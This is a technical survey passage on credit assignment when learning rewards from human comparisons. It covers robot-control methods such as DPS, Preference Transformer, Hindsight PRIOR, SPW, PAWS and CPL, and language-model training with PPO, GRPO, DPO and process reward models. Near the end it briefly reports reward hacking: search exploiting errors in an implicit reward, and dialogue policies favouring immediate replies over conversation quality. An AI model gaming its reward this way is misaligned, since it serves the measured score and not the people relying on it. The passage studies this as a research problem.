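Their algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS), is for tasks with a finite number of states and actions. It describes a trajectory by counting how many times the agent took each action in each state. For a comparison of trajectories A and B, let x be the list of counts for A minus the list for B. The label y is +0.5 if the person prefers A and −0.5 if they prefer B. With r for the unknown list of rewards, the theory assumes that

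P(A ≻ B) = 0.5 + r · x

where r · x is the difference between the two returns. This replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, so it makes sense only if the difference stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The advantage is that y equals r · x on average, which makes the fitting an ordinary regression problem.

The program starts with a *prior*, a belief that each reward is probably near 0, and updates it to a *posterior* after each comparison. The mean of the posterior is

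r̂ = (λI + Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ Σ y x

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the variance of the noise in the labels divided by the variance of the prior.

For example, suppose a task has three states, A, B and C, and its rewards don't depend on the action. Both variances are 1, so λ is also 1. The person first prefers a segment that visits A and B to one that visits C twice, then prefers a segment that visits A and C to one that visits B and C.

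| Posterior mean | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any comparison | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After {A, B} beats {C, C} | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.14 |
| After {A, C} also beats {B, C} | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.14 |

In the first comparison, x is (1, 1, −2). The squares of its entries add up to 6, so the formula multiplies x by 0.5 / (1 + 6), or about 0.07. C loses twice as much as A and B each gain because the losing segment visited it twice. A and B share the credit equally only because the prior treated them alike. Among sets of rewards that fit equally well, the prior favours the one with the smallest sum of squares. For Hopper's five steps, that sum is 5 if the steps share the credit equally and 25 if one step gets all of it.

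The second comparison separates A from B because its segments differ only in how often they visit A and B. Both visit C once, so x is (1, −1, 0). The formula multiplies x by 0.5 / (1 + 2), or about 0.17, and adds the result to the earlier means. Addition is enough here because the two comparisons' lists of differences are at right angles.

The posterior also shows how much uncertainty remains. The variance of the difference between A's reward and B's starts at 2. It is still 2 after the first comparison, which contained no information about that difference, and falls to 0.67 after the second. The variance of the sum of all three rewards stays at 3 however many equal-length segments people compare. The entries of x always add up to 0, so the data can't determine a constant added to every reward, and the rewards still have no fixed zero point.

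DPS uses this uncertainty to decide what to try. In each round it draws two sets of rewards from the posterior, along with two guesses about which actions lead to which states. It calculates the best policy for each draw, runs both policies and asks the person which trajectory is better. When the posterior is wide, the draws differ a lot, so the agent tries varied behaviour. As the posterior narrows, the policies change less from round to round.

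Novoseller and colleagues prove a *no-regret* theorem for DPS, which they believe was the first for preference-based reinforcement learning. Regret has a different meaning here from the one in Knox's model of preferences. It is the total reward that the agent loses during learning because it doesn't follow the best policy from the start, counting both of the policies that it runs in each round. With S states, A actions and T steps of experience, the theorem gives the expected regret an eventual growth rate of

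S √(2AT log A)

Four times as much experience therefore doubles the total loss and halves the average loss per step. This average tends to zero, which is what "no-regret" means.

The theorem covers only long-run behavior, so it can't be used to calculate how many comparisons are enough. It holds only with probability 1 − δ, where δ is a chance of failure that the designer chooses. It requires episodes of fixed length and people whose answers follow the straight-line formula, so it doesn't cover the Bradley–Terry model, although Novoseller and colleagues suggest that the proof could extend to other models. It also doesn't guarantee that DPS will recover the true rewards, because the proof ignores anything that can't affect the choice of policy, such as a constant added to the reward for every step.

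They tested DPS on three small simulated tasks, running each algorithm 100 times. One was RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions, and where the agent can settle for a small, easy reward far from a larger one. The others were randomly generated tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, and Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. DPS did much better than EPMC, a method with probabilistic credit assignment by Wirth and Fürnkranz. It was also competitive with a similar algorithm that received the true reward at every step.

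These results don't show how much of the improvement came from better credit assignment. EPMC explores by sometimes acting at random, and it assumes that both trajectories start in the same state, which wasn't true in Mountain Car. A program generated all the preferences from summed rewards, so the assumption that a trajectory's utility is the sum of its steps' utilities had to be true. The best results often came from versions of DPS that replaced linear regression with Gaussian processes, which are more flexible but aren't covered by the theorem.

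Two of the results relate to the ambiguities described earlier. In RiverSwim, most versions did best with slightly noisy preferences, because nearly perfect answers made it harder for the agent to give up the small reward. DPS succeeded in Mountain Car even though episodes ended when the car reached the top, which breaks the fixed-length assumption. A likely reason is that people's choices between whole episodes of different lengths reveal the zero point. If a 100-step episode beats a 500-step one, the extra 400 steps probably had negative total reward.

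### When the person sees more than the reward model

A reward model that scores each step separately relies on the *Markov assumption*, here that the value of a step depends only on the current state and action, so earlier events matter only if the state includes them. Wirth and colleagues warn that this assumption is easy to break if the person giving feedback has information about the state that the policy lacks.

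A delivery robot's recorded state might contain only its position and speed, while a person watching video of the robot can also see whether the floor is wet. If two clips have the same positions and speeds but the robot skids through a puddle in one of them, the person will prefer the other. The reward model has to give both clips the same return, so it predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers each one. Dividing the credit differently among the steps can't fix this, because the recorded state doesn't include the cause of the preference.

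If a reward model lacks a feature that affects preferences, it can attribute that feature's effect to the features it does have. Suppose a corridor is worth +1 when dry and −3 when wet, and it is wet half the time. With enough comparisons, a linear model like the one in DPS, but with no feature for water, would learn the average, −1, and the robot would take another route worth 0. This is the right choice if the robot can't detect water either. But if the corridor later becomes wet only 10% of the time, its average value rises to +0.6, and a robot using the old reward model would still avoid it.

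The error is harder to limit if the hidden fact depends on the robot's own actions. If the robot drops its parcel and the person dislikes everything it does afterwards, the reward model can lower only the scores of the places where the robot drove without the parcel, which may be on the best route. Adding the missing fact to the state (here, whether the parcel is on board) would make the assumption true again. A neural reward model that takes in the whole sequence can also help if the relevant fact is something that happened earlier in the clip, but it can't recover information that the recorded states never contained.

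## Methods that improve credit assignment in control tasks

Researchers have tried to improve per-step credit assignment from the same kind of comparisons by weighting the steps inside the reward model, adding outside information about which steps matter, training the policy on whole segments, or fitting the policy without a reward model. All the tests described here used simulated robots.

### Weighting steps inside the reward model

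The standard reward model scores a step from its state and action alone, and every step counts equally towards the total. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped both assumptions. In their model, the reward r_t can depend on everything in the segment up to step t. Each step also has a weight w_t, which depends on the whole segment, including what happens later. The predicted preference is

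P(A ≻ B) = σ( Σ w_t(A) r_t(A) − Σ w_t(B) r_t(B) )

If every weight is 1 and the rewards ignore history, this is the standard model.

A transformer, the kind of neural network used in most language models, calculates both the reward and the weight w_t for each step. It processes the segment in order and produces a summary of events up to each step. An *attention* layer then turns each summary into a reward and measures how relevant each step is to every other step. For each step, the layer converts these relevance scores into shares that add up to 1, and w_t is the average share that step t receives. Training fits the weights and rewards together to the ordinary comparisons, so nobody has to label the weights.

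However, Kim and colleagues train the policy using only r_t as the reward and discard the weights w_t. Suppose Hopper's crouch and take-off both have a reward of 2, but the crouch has a weight of 0.05 and the take-off 0.6. The take-off then contributes twelve times as much to the predicted preference, but the agent receives a reward of 2 for each. The weights can still help indirectly, because a step with a small weight has little effect on how the reward model is fitted.

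In these *offline* tests, the agent learned from a fixed dataset and couldn't try anything new. The researchers labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves, then trained agents on each reward model with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm. The baselines were a reward model like that of Christiano and colleagues and an LSTM, an older type of network that takes in the history but gives every step equal weight. Each row of the table shows the average score over four datasets. Scores are success rates for the robot arm and are relative to an expert's score for the others.

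| | True reward | Standard model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

Preference Transformer beat both baselines on nine of the twelve datasets. The largest gain was in the mazes, where the robot's heading matters. But the LSTM baseline differs from Preference Transformer in both architecture and weighting, so this comparison doesn't show how much the weighting helped.

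There is clearer evidence that the history helps. With 300 comparisons, Hopper learned a double backflip from a reward model that uses the history, but failed to learn it from a standard one. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't count rotations. Kim and colleagues show the weights for two maze segments. The weights rose sharply as the robot turned towards the goal in the successful segment, and as it flipped over in the failed one. Two segments aren't enough to establish that the weights are usually highest at the decisive moments.

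A program also labeled the same pairs by choosing the segment with the higher true return. Its labels often differed from the human ones, for example because it did not account for the robot's direction of movement. On some of the easier tasks, the baselines did better with the program's labels than with human ones. Tests with simulated labels can therefore overstate how well a method would work with human labels.

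### Taking importance from a world model

Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons. To choose among them, Verma and Metcalf's method, Hindsight PRIOR, estimates how important each step is (*Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, 2024).

The estimate comes from a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. This network is also a transformer, so it has attention weights that indicate how much each earlier step contributed to a prediction. Once a segment is complete, the program takes the attention α_t on each step and divides the segment's predicted return G in the same proportions. It then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

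loss = preference loss + λ · average of (r_t − α_t G)²

If the predicted return of Hopper's five-step flip is 5 and the attention on the steps is 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the targets are 0.5, 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. These add to 5, so moving the rewards to the targets doesn't change the predicted preference. The penalty therefore favours one division of the credit among many that fit the preferences equally well. The agent also receives this division, because it trains on the rewards r_t.

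Verma and Metcalf give an argument for why attention used to predict motion might match people's reasons for a preference. They argue that people judge a behaviour by the few moments that summarise it, and that the moments most useful for predicting what follows make a good summary. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the attention picked out the point where the character jumped from a platform towards a rope.

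But a moment can matter to a person without affecting what happens next, as when a robot arm briefly scrapes a table. Attention also can't be negative, so all the targets in a segment have the same sign as its return. If Hopper stumbles in an otherwise good clip, and the stumble strongly affects the rest of the movement, the penalty pushes up the reward for stumbling. Verma and Metcalf say they don't expect attention to match a person's reward function, and that different people may find different states important.

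Experiments with Hindsight PRIOR used six Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm does things like opening a door, and three walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC). The agents collected new behaviour throughout training, and a program labelled pairs of behaviours by comparing their true returns. The four baselines were PEBBLE and three methods that, like Hindsight PRIOR, build on it. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before it gets any feedback and rescores old experience whenever the reward model changes.

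The score was the agent's performance as a fraction of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over the whole of training, so it reflects both how fast an agent learns and how good it becomes. Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 on Meta-World, compared with 0.53 to 0.56 for the baselines, and 0.59 on DMC, compared with 0.48 to 0.55. These scores are 20% and 15% higher than the baseline average, and 18% and 7% higher than the best baseline. Verma and Metcalf describe the 20% and 15% gains as more reward recovered, although the Meta-World scores are success rates. On two of the three DMC tasks, at least one baseline scored higher than Hindsight PRIOR.

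Other experiments changed one part of the method at a time:

- Dividing the return equally among the steps, with the same kind of penalty, did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, but worse than dividing it by attention. The benefit therefore depends on where the credit goes.
- Giving the reward model information about the dynamics in another way, without redistributing the return, also improved on PEBBLE but not on Hindsight PRIOR.
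- Making λ so large that the penalty swamped the preferences stopped the agent from learning anything. Attention can help to divide the credit, but it doesn't contain the task.

These experiments show that the attention weights are useful when the labels come from hand-written rewards. Because no people gave labels, the experiments can't show whether the weights match people's reasons for their preferences.

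### Borrowing importance from a demonstration

An expert demonstration is another source of information about which steps matter. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use one in a method called search-based preference weighting (SPW). For each step of a segment, the program searches the demonstration for the most similar state and action and records the distance d_t. The weight of the step is

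w_t = exp(−d_t / τ) / Σ exp(−d / τ)

where the sum runs over all the steps in the segment. With τ = 0.7, the best setting in their tests, distances of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then fits a reward model to the comparisons using the weighted sum of the rewards, as in Preference Transformer. The difference is that the weights are fixed before the fitting starts.

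Gao and colleagues found that, without the weights, the standard reward model gave nearly the same score to every step in a segment in a task where the robot closes a box. In another task, where it pulls out a peg, more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05, but most of the learned ones were around 0.4 to 0.5. This may be because the loss acts equally on all the steps in a segment. The researchers suggest instead that the loss stops pushing the two segments apart once the preferred one scores higher, but this is less likely, because the push only weakens as the gap grows.

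An evaluation on eight Meta-World tasks compared SPW with other offline methods, using one demonstration and 100 or 200 simulated labels. With 200 labels, SPW averaged a 69% success rate, compared with 42% for the standard reward model, 39% for Preference Transformer and 56% for LiRE, which uses ranked lists and was the best baseline without a demonstration. The demonstration gave SPW an advantage, but three other methods that combined a demonstration with the preferences averaged only 31% to 45%.

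The poor result for Preference Transformer shows that its gains depend on the task. Gao and colleagues chose Meta-World partly because earlier work had found that agents can get high returns with incorrect rewards on the D4RL collection of datasets. Kim and colleagues took their maze, Hopper and Walker2d datasets from D4RL, so a high score on those datasets is weak evidence of good credit assignment.

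Gao and colleagues also combined their own weights with Hindsight PRIOR's penalty. On three tasks with 200 labels, the combination succeeded 33% to 38% of the time, while SPW alone succeeded 48% to 75% of the time. They think the penalty conflicts with the preference loss. In a small test with 200 labels from experienced human annotators, SPW succeeded in 56% of attempts to close the box and 70% of attempts to sweep an object into a hole. Preference Transformer succeeded in 19% and 39% of attempts at the same two tasks.

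However, a step that looks nothing like the demonstration gets a low weight, even if it decided the preference. Suppose that in one clip the arm reaches for a box correctly and then knocks it over. If the person prefers the other clip, the fitting lowers the scores of the correct reach more than the score of the mistake. Clips in which the same reach leads to success can correct this, but only if people compare enough of them.

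### Training on whole segments

PAWS (preference learning with advantage-weighted segments), by Taranovic and colleagues, trains the policy using only segment totals. This avoids the mismatch of fitting a model to segment totals but training the policy on its single-step scores.

They fit an advantage function A(s, a) to the comparisons in the usual way, assuming that people judge by regret. For each segment in a fixed dataset, they add up the step scores to get A(segment). The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better segments. It maximises

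Σ over segments [ exp( A(segment) / λ ) · Σ over steps log π(a | s) ]

If three segments have totals of 2, 1 and 0 and λ is 1, their weights are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, or 67%, 24% and 9% of the total. All the actions within a segment get the same weight. If the segments are equally long, adding a constant to every step's score multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the missing zero point doesn't affect these percentages.

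The exponential comes from an optimisation problem. Among all ways of reweighting the segments that stay within a set distance of the original data, this one gives the highest average total. The limit protects the policy from moving to behaviour that the dataset doesn't cover. A smaller λ puts more trust in the scores but leaves fewer segments with a real influence. Taranovic and colleagues choose λ by the *effective sample size*,

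n = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of a segment. In the example, n is about 2 out of 3. They set it to 10% of the segments for Meta-World and 30% for the locomotion tasks.

The main tests used ten Meta-World tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. The data came from four policies, ranging from poor to good. The labels were based on how likely the best of these policies was to take the recorded actions.

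| Average success rate (%) | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of the data | 46 | 57 |
| Standard offline method (IQL on learned advantages) | 49 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 | 74 |
| PAWS, simple network | 51 | 78 |
| PAWS, transformer | 52 | 78 |

PAWS clearly outperforms other methods with 500 preference comparisons, but only barely with 50. On each of four locomotion tasks, one of its two versions had the highest return, though the better version differed between tasks.

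The most informative experiment kept the learned advantage function and changed only how the policy used it. When each action was weighted by its own score instead of its segment's total, success with 500 comparisons fell from 78% to 67% for the simple network and to 63% for the transformer. In another test, the researchers trained the advantage function on 64-step segments, then shortened the segments for the policy update. Success fell from 78% at 64 steps to 76% at 32, 70% at 16 and 64% at 8.

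PAWS avoids per-step credit assignment but doesn't solve it. If a segment contains a good approach followed by a mistake, the policy learns both with the same weight. The test data suited this method because each segment came from a single policy and was likely to be fairly good or fairly bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues say that weighting individual actions would probably do better if quality varied at random from step to step.

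Ten people also each provided 50 comparisons per task for two tasks. In opening a door, the two versions of PAWS succeeded 82% and 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer. In pressing a button, their success rates were 57% and 56%, compared with 55%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Fitting the policy directly

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) needs neither a reward model nor a separate advantage function. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, also assume that people judge by regret, and so by advantages under the best policy. They then use a result from *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to keep its actions varied as well as to earn reward. In that setting, the best policy π\* satisfies

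A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

where α sets how much the variety matters. The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore replace the advantages in the Bradley–Terry formula. Leaving out discounting, this gives

P(A ≻ B) = σ( α Σ log π(a | s) over A − α Σ log π(a | s) over B )

Suppose α is 1 and each segment has two steps. If the policy gives the actions in A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and those in B 0.5 and 0.25, the products are 0.25 for A and 0.125 for B. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125), or about 67%. If the person prefers A, training makes the actions in A more likely and those in B less likely.

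The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so the program can't add a constant to every log-probability, which removes the problem of the missing zero point. But the loss still contains only sums over segments, and Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that many policies can have the same loss. Some of these policies favour actions that never appear in the data, so the researchers reduce the weight of the losing segment in the formula, which favours policies that make all the recorded actions more likely. This keeps the policy close to the data, but it doesn't identify which action in the winning segment was the good one.

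On six Meta-World tasks, Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with learning a reward model and then training with IQL. CPL did better on five tasks when the agent received the state directly. When the agent received images, CPL did better on four tasks if every pair of segments was labelled, and about equally well on most tasks with fewer labels. It trained 1.6 times as fast and needed less than a quarter as many network parameters. However, labelling every pair of 2,500 segments takes about 3.1 million comparisons, and even the smaller budgets were 10,000. In the tests of PAWS, CPL averaged 43% with 50 comparisons, worse than plain imitation, and 68% with 500.

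Hejna and colleagues also used the human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected for Hopper and Walker2d. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons, so they first trained a network to predict preferences between whole segments, then used it to label many more pairs. CPL did much better than Preference Transformer on one of the four datasets (109 against 87) and much worse on another (48 against 77). They suspect that the regret model didn't fit the latter dataset, because a single person had labelled it using rules planned in advance.

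### Simulated and human labels

Most of this evidence comes from simulated labels.

| Method | Source of labels in the main tests | Tests with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | the researchers | the main tests |
| Hindsight PRIOR | program comparing true returns | none |
| SPW | simulated | 200 labels on each of two tasks |
| PAWS | best policy's action probabilities | ten people, 50 labels each on two tasks |
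| CPL | regret estimated with an expert agent | four datasets with 100 or 500 labels |

The simulated labels often match the assumptions of the method being tested. Hindsight PRIOR assumes that people compare total rewards, and its labels were produced by comparing total rewards. PAWS and CPL assume that people judge by regret, and their labels came from estimates of the advantage. These tests measure how well each method works if its model of human judgement is right. The results with human labels are more mixed, and the samples are small.

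### Missing information or mismatched use

Verma and Metcalf attribute poor credit assignment to missing information about which steps mattered, while Taranovic and colleagues emphasise the mismatch between fitting the reward model to whole segments and using it on individual steps.

SPW supports the first explanation, since adding information from a demonstration to a standard reward model raised average success from 42% to 69%. The result with equal division in Hindsight PRIOR also supports it. The main evidence for the second explanation is that PAWS improved the policy without new information, just by using the same advantage function on whole segments.

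The explanations are compatible, and the mismatch does harm largely because information is missing. If the comparisons determined the score of every step, using those scores one at a time would be safe. Another, simpler possible reason for the success of PAWS is that adding up 64 scores averages out some of their errors. When all the actions in a segment are similarly good, the total is a less noisy guide to each action than that action's own score.

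More comparisons could help distinguish between the two explanations. As people compare more, and more varied, segments of the same length, the gap between segment-level and step-level use should close if missing information is the main problem, but some of it should remain if the mismatch does independent harm. In the PAWS experiments, when the number of comparisons rose tenfold to 500, the gap stayed at 11 percentage points for the simple network and widened from 8 to 15 for the transformer. This favours the mismatch explanation, but 500 comparisons are far too few to determine every step's score in tasks like these.

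A better test would train advantage functions with and without extra information about the steps, then use each one at both the step level and the segment level. If the extra information made the step-level results as good as the segment-level results, missing information would be the main cause of the difference. The test should also include segments in which good and bad actions alternate. Neither Verma and Metcalf nor Taranovic and colleagues ran this experiment.

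### Detecting bad credit

A reward model with bad credit assignment typically predicts preferences between new segments accurately but ranks the steps within a segment badly or trains a poor policy. Segment accuracy alone can't reveal the problem, because it depends only on each segment's total predicted reward.

In a simulated task with a known reward, a developer can check the ranking directly with *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 if two lists put the steps in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the true rewards for Hopper's five steps are 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, and the learned ones are 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The totals match, but the rank correlation is −0.25. Taranovic and colleagues applied the same measure to their trained policies, comparing how likely the policy and the expert were to take each action in a segment. The average correlation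 was 0.05 with step-level updates and 0.22 with PAWS, so even PAWS recovered little of the expert's ranking.

If people judge by regret, the learned scores should resemble advantages, which can rank steps differently from the true reward. A low correlation with the true reward therefore isn't always a fault, and the scores are worth comparing with advantages too.

When the true reward is unknown, the developer can check credit assignment by plotting the reward model's scores along a few segments and looking for a nearly flat line, or for peaks at moments that don't seem to matter. People can also mark the moment that decided their preference. Comparing much shorter clips is another check, although people find very short clips harder to judge.

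If the policy is poor, the developer still has to rule out causes other than credit assignment. In a simulator, training the same algorithm on the true reward shows whether it can learn the task. If it can, the developer can check how the reward model ranks steps within the segments that people compared. A bad ranking there points to a credit assignment problem. If the ranking is good on those segments but bad on the new policy's behaviour, the policy has probably moved outside the reward model's training distribution.

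## Credit within a language model's answer

A language model usually gets a score only for its finished answer, so training has to turn that one number into a correction for each of hundreds of tokens.

### One score for many tokens

PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, adds this score to the reward for the last token (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024, *From r to Q*). The other tokens get only the penalty for drifting from the original model, which gives no information about how to raise the score (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

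To estimate which tokens helped, PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final score from the text so far. With V_t for its prediction just before token t and r_t for the reward at that token, the program calculates

δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

where the prediction after the last token is 0. If δ_t is negative, the token made the outcome worse than the critic expected. The estimated advantage of a token adds a fading share of the later surprises:

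A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

A λ of 0 relies entirely on the critic, while a λ of 1 relies on the score that the answer really received.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the language model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney, not Melbourne." One of the answer's ten tokens, counting the comma and the full stop, is wrong. The reward model gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and the language model writes "Canberra" four times out of five. Ignoring the penalty, a perfect critic predicts a reward of 0.8 through the word "is" and 0 after "Sydney".

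Other algorithms have no critic. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the standard deviation and gives the result to every token in that answer. If it samples five answers and only this one is wrong, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so every token in this answer gets −2. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) works similarly, but compares each answer's score with the average score of the others.

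| | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Sydney | , | not | Melbourne | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, λ = 0.95 | −0.62 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Under uniform credit, undeserved credit and blame tend to cancel across answers. Each token in the four correct answers gets +0.5, and each token in the wrong answer gets −2. If all five answers open with the same five words, the total for each of those words is 0. "Sydney" occurs only in the wrong answer, so it is the only word whose probability falls at that point. Long answers soon diverge, and then the credit and blame cancel only on average, over many samples, so uniform credit adds noise to learning more than it pushes learning in the wrong direction.

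A perfect critic would remove most of this noise, but real critics are hard to train. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to tutor in maths, write documents and advise patients, with another language model playing the user. PPO with a critic scored 20.1, 36.4 and 54.8 on the three tasks, while GRPO, which has no critic, scored 21.4, 37.3 and 61.7. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, report success rates of 78.2% for PPO and 80.1% for GRPO on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

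VinePPO replaces the critic with extra sampling, as *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) explains. It stops at an intermediate point, has the model finish the answer several times from there and averages the scores. In the example, continuations from "is" would average about 0.8 and continuations from "Sydney" about 0. Wang and colleagues estimate that this kind of sampling takes 8 to 10 times as many samples.

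### Spreading the score by attention

Chan and colleagues get a denser signal from the reward model. This model is a transformer, so its last layer gives each token an attention weight when it calculates the score. Their method, attention-based credit (ABC), averages these weights over the layer's attention heads, rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer, and gives each token that share of the score. If the wrong answer scores −2 and "Sydney" has half of the attention, "Sydney" gets −1 and the other nine tokens share the remaining −1.

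The shares add up to 1, so a complete answer has the same total reward as before, and the best policy stays the same. ABC gives a positive reward to a false word that attracts attention in a good answer. Hindsight PRIOR, which used attention in a similar way for robots, has the same weakness.

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with the usual method of giving the reward at the end, and with splitting it evenly among the tokens. The table shows the average reward-model score during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

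| Task and model | Score at the end | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries, GPT-J | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Attention clearly helped with the film reviews, where ABC matched the best score of ordinary training in fewer than half as many steps. The difference on summaries was within the margin of error. In dialogue, the even split produced 0.66 of the 0.77 points gained, although it contains no information about which tokens mattered. The even split probably helps because the critic no longer has to predict a reward hundreds of tokens away. The critic's error was indeed much lower with ABC.

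In another test, Chan and colleagues set the length of the film reviews, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. As the reviews grew longer, training with a single score at the end became less stable and more runs failed. Training stayed stable with all the denser rewards, including the even split. They didn't search extensively for better settings, so careful tuning might have prevented some of the failures.

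Later results only partly agree. *RED* (2024), which redistributes the score differently, reports consistent gains over a single final reward on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues found no general benefit from dividing a conversation's score among its turns in random shares that were equal on average. With RLOO, this raised the result in maths tutoring from 21.8 to 24.0 and lowered it slightly on the other two tasks. RLOO has no critic, so it couldn't benefit from making a critic's predictions easier.

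### Reading token rewards out of a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, as contrastive preference learning does for robots. With π for the policy in training and π₀ for the original model, DPO assumes that

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) )

The original derivation treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov and colleagues show that the formula also assigns a reward to each token. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token contributes

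β log( π(token | text so far) / π₀(token | text so far) )

If β is 0.1 and training lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.2 to 0.05, "Sydney" contributes 0.1 × log 0.25, or −0.14. If "Canberra" rises from 0.8 to 0.95, it contributes +0.02.

These contributions are more than a by-product of the algebra. For the policy that is optimal under some token-level reward r, Rafailov and colleagues prove that the contribution of token t equals

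r_t + V\*_{t+1} − V\*_t

where V\* is the best expected future reward, including the penalty for drift. This has the same form as PPO's δ_t, so it is an advantage. When the program adds up the contributions, the intermediate values of V\* cancel and leave the answer's total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both answers have the same prompt, so that value cancels too, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model again.

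DPO can therefore represent any token-level reward, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy. It may not find the right one, because the loss constrains only each answer's total reward. The training data help most when two answers differ in one place. If the answers are identical until one says "Canberra" and the other "Sydney", the contributions of the shared opening cancel exactly, so the comparison can affect only the model's choice of that word and what follows it.

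In a 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they then changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The token rewards changed at both errors and hardly anywhere else. This is promising, but a few examples can't show how often the method works, so Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

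They also used the trained policy to search for more likely answers by keeping several partial answers at once. Keeping five raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse, which suggests the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

More recent work is less favourable to rewards for single tokens. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues that rewards derived from a policy in this way are poor, and Wang and colleagues cite it for the danger of overfitting. In their maths-tutoring runs, the reward for the same token kept fluctuating during training, and high rewards moved arbitrarily between words such as "with" and "please". The ranking of replies by their summed token rewards, however, settled early.

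### Phrases and reasoning steps

Scoring phrases or sentences involves the same trade-off as cutting a robot's behaviour into segments. SP3O's toxicity test, for example, compared sentences.

In mathematics, the natural unit for assigning credit is a step of the solution. A *process reward model* learns to score each step, usually from labels that mark steps as right or wrong. The best-known early example is in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. Wang and colleagues credit such models with large gains in mathematical reasoning, but report that training them has taken up to 800,000 human labels.

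A program can instead produce the labels by sampling continuations. If nine out of ten continuations from the second step reach the right answer but only one in ten does so after the third, the third step is probably wrong. This saves human labour but requires extra sampling and a final answer that a program can check, which an essay or a piece of advice doesn't have.

Rewarding every step doesn't guarantee good credit assignment. Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, has built-in step rewards. In a single run by Liu and colleagues, adding them to the training signal raised the success rate only from 85.9% to 87.5%. These rewards are mostly small penalties for moving, so they don't identify which move made the puzzle unsolvable.

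### Conversations and agents

In a conversation or a task with many tool calls, credit must also be divided among the model's replies. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates which replies helped from which tokens mattered within each reply, and trains one critic to estimate both.

The simplest method gives the same advantage to every token of every turn. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes how a useful question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake then all get equal credit. If every conversation in a GRPO group ends with the same score, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

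Another option is to judge each reply on its own, so that there is no credit to divide among turns. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates several replies to the same user turn, pairs better ones with worse ones and trains on the pairs with DPO. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that policies trained this way tend to improve the immediate reply at the expense of the conversation. For instance, a question that clarifies what a student needs may look worse than an immediate answer.

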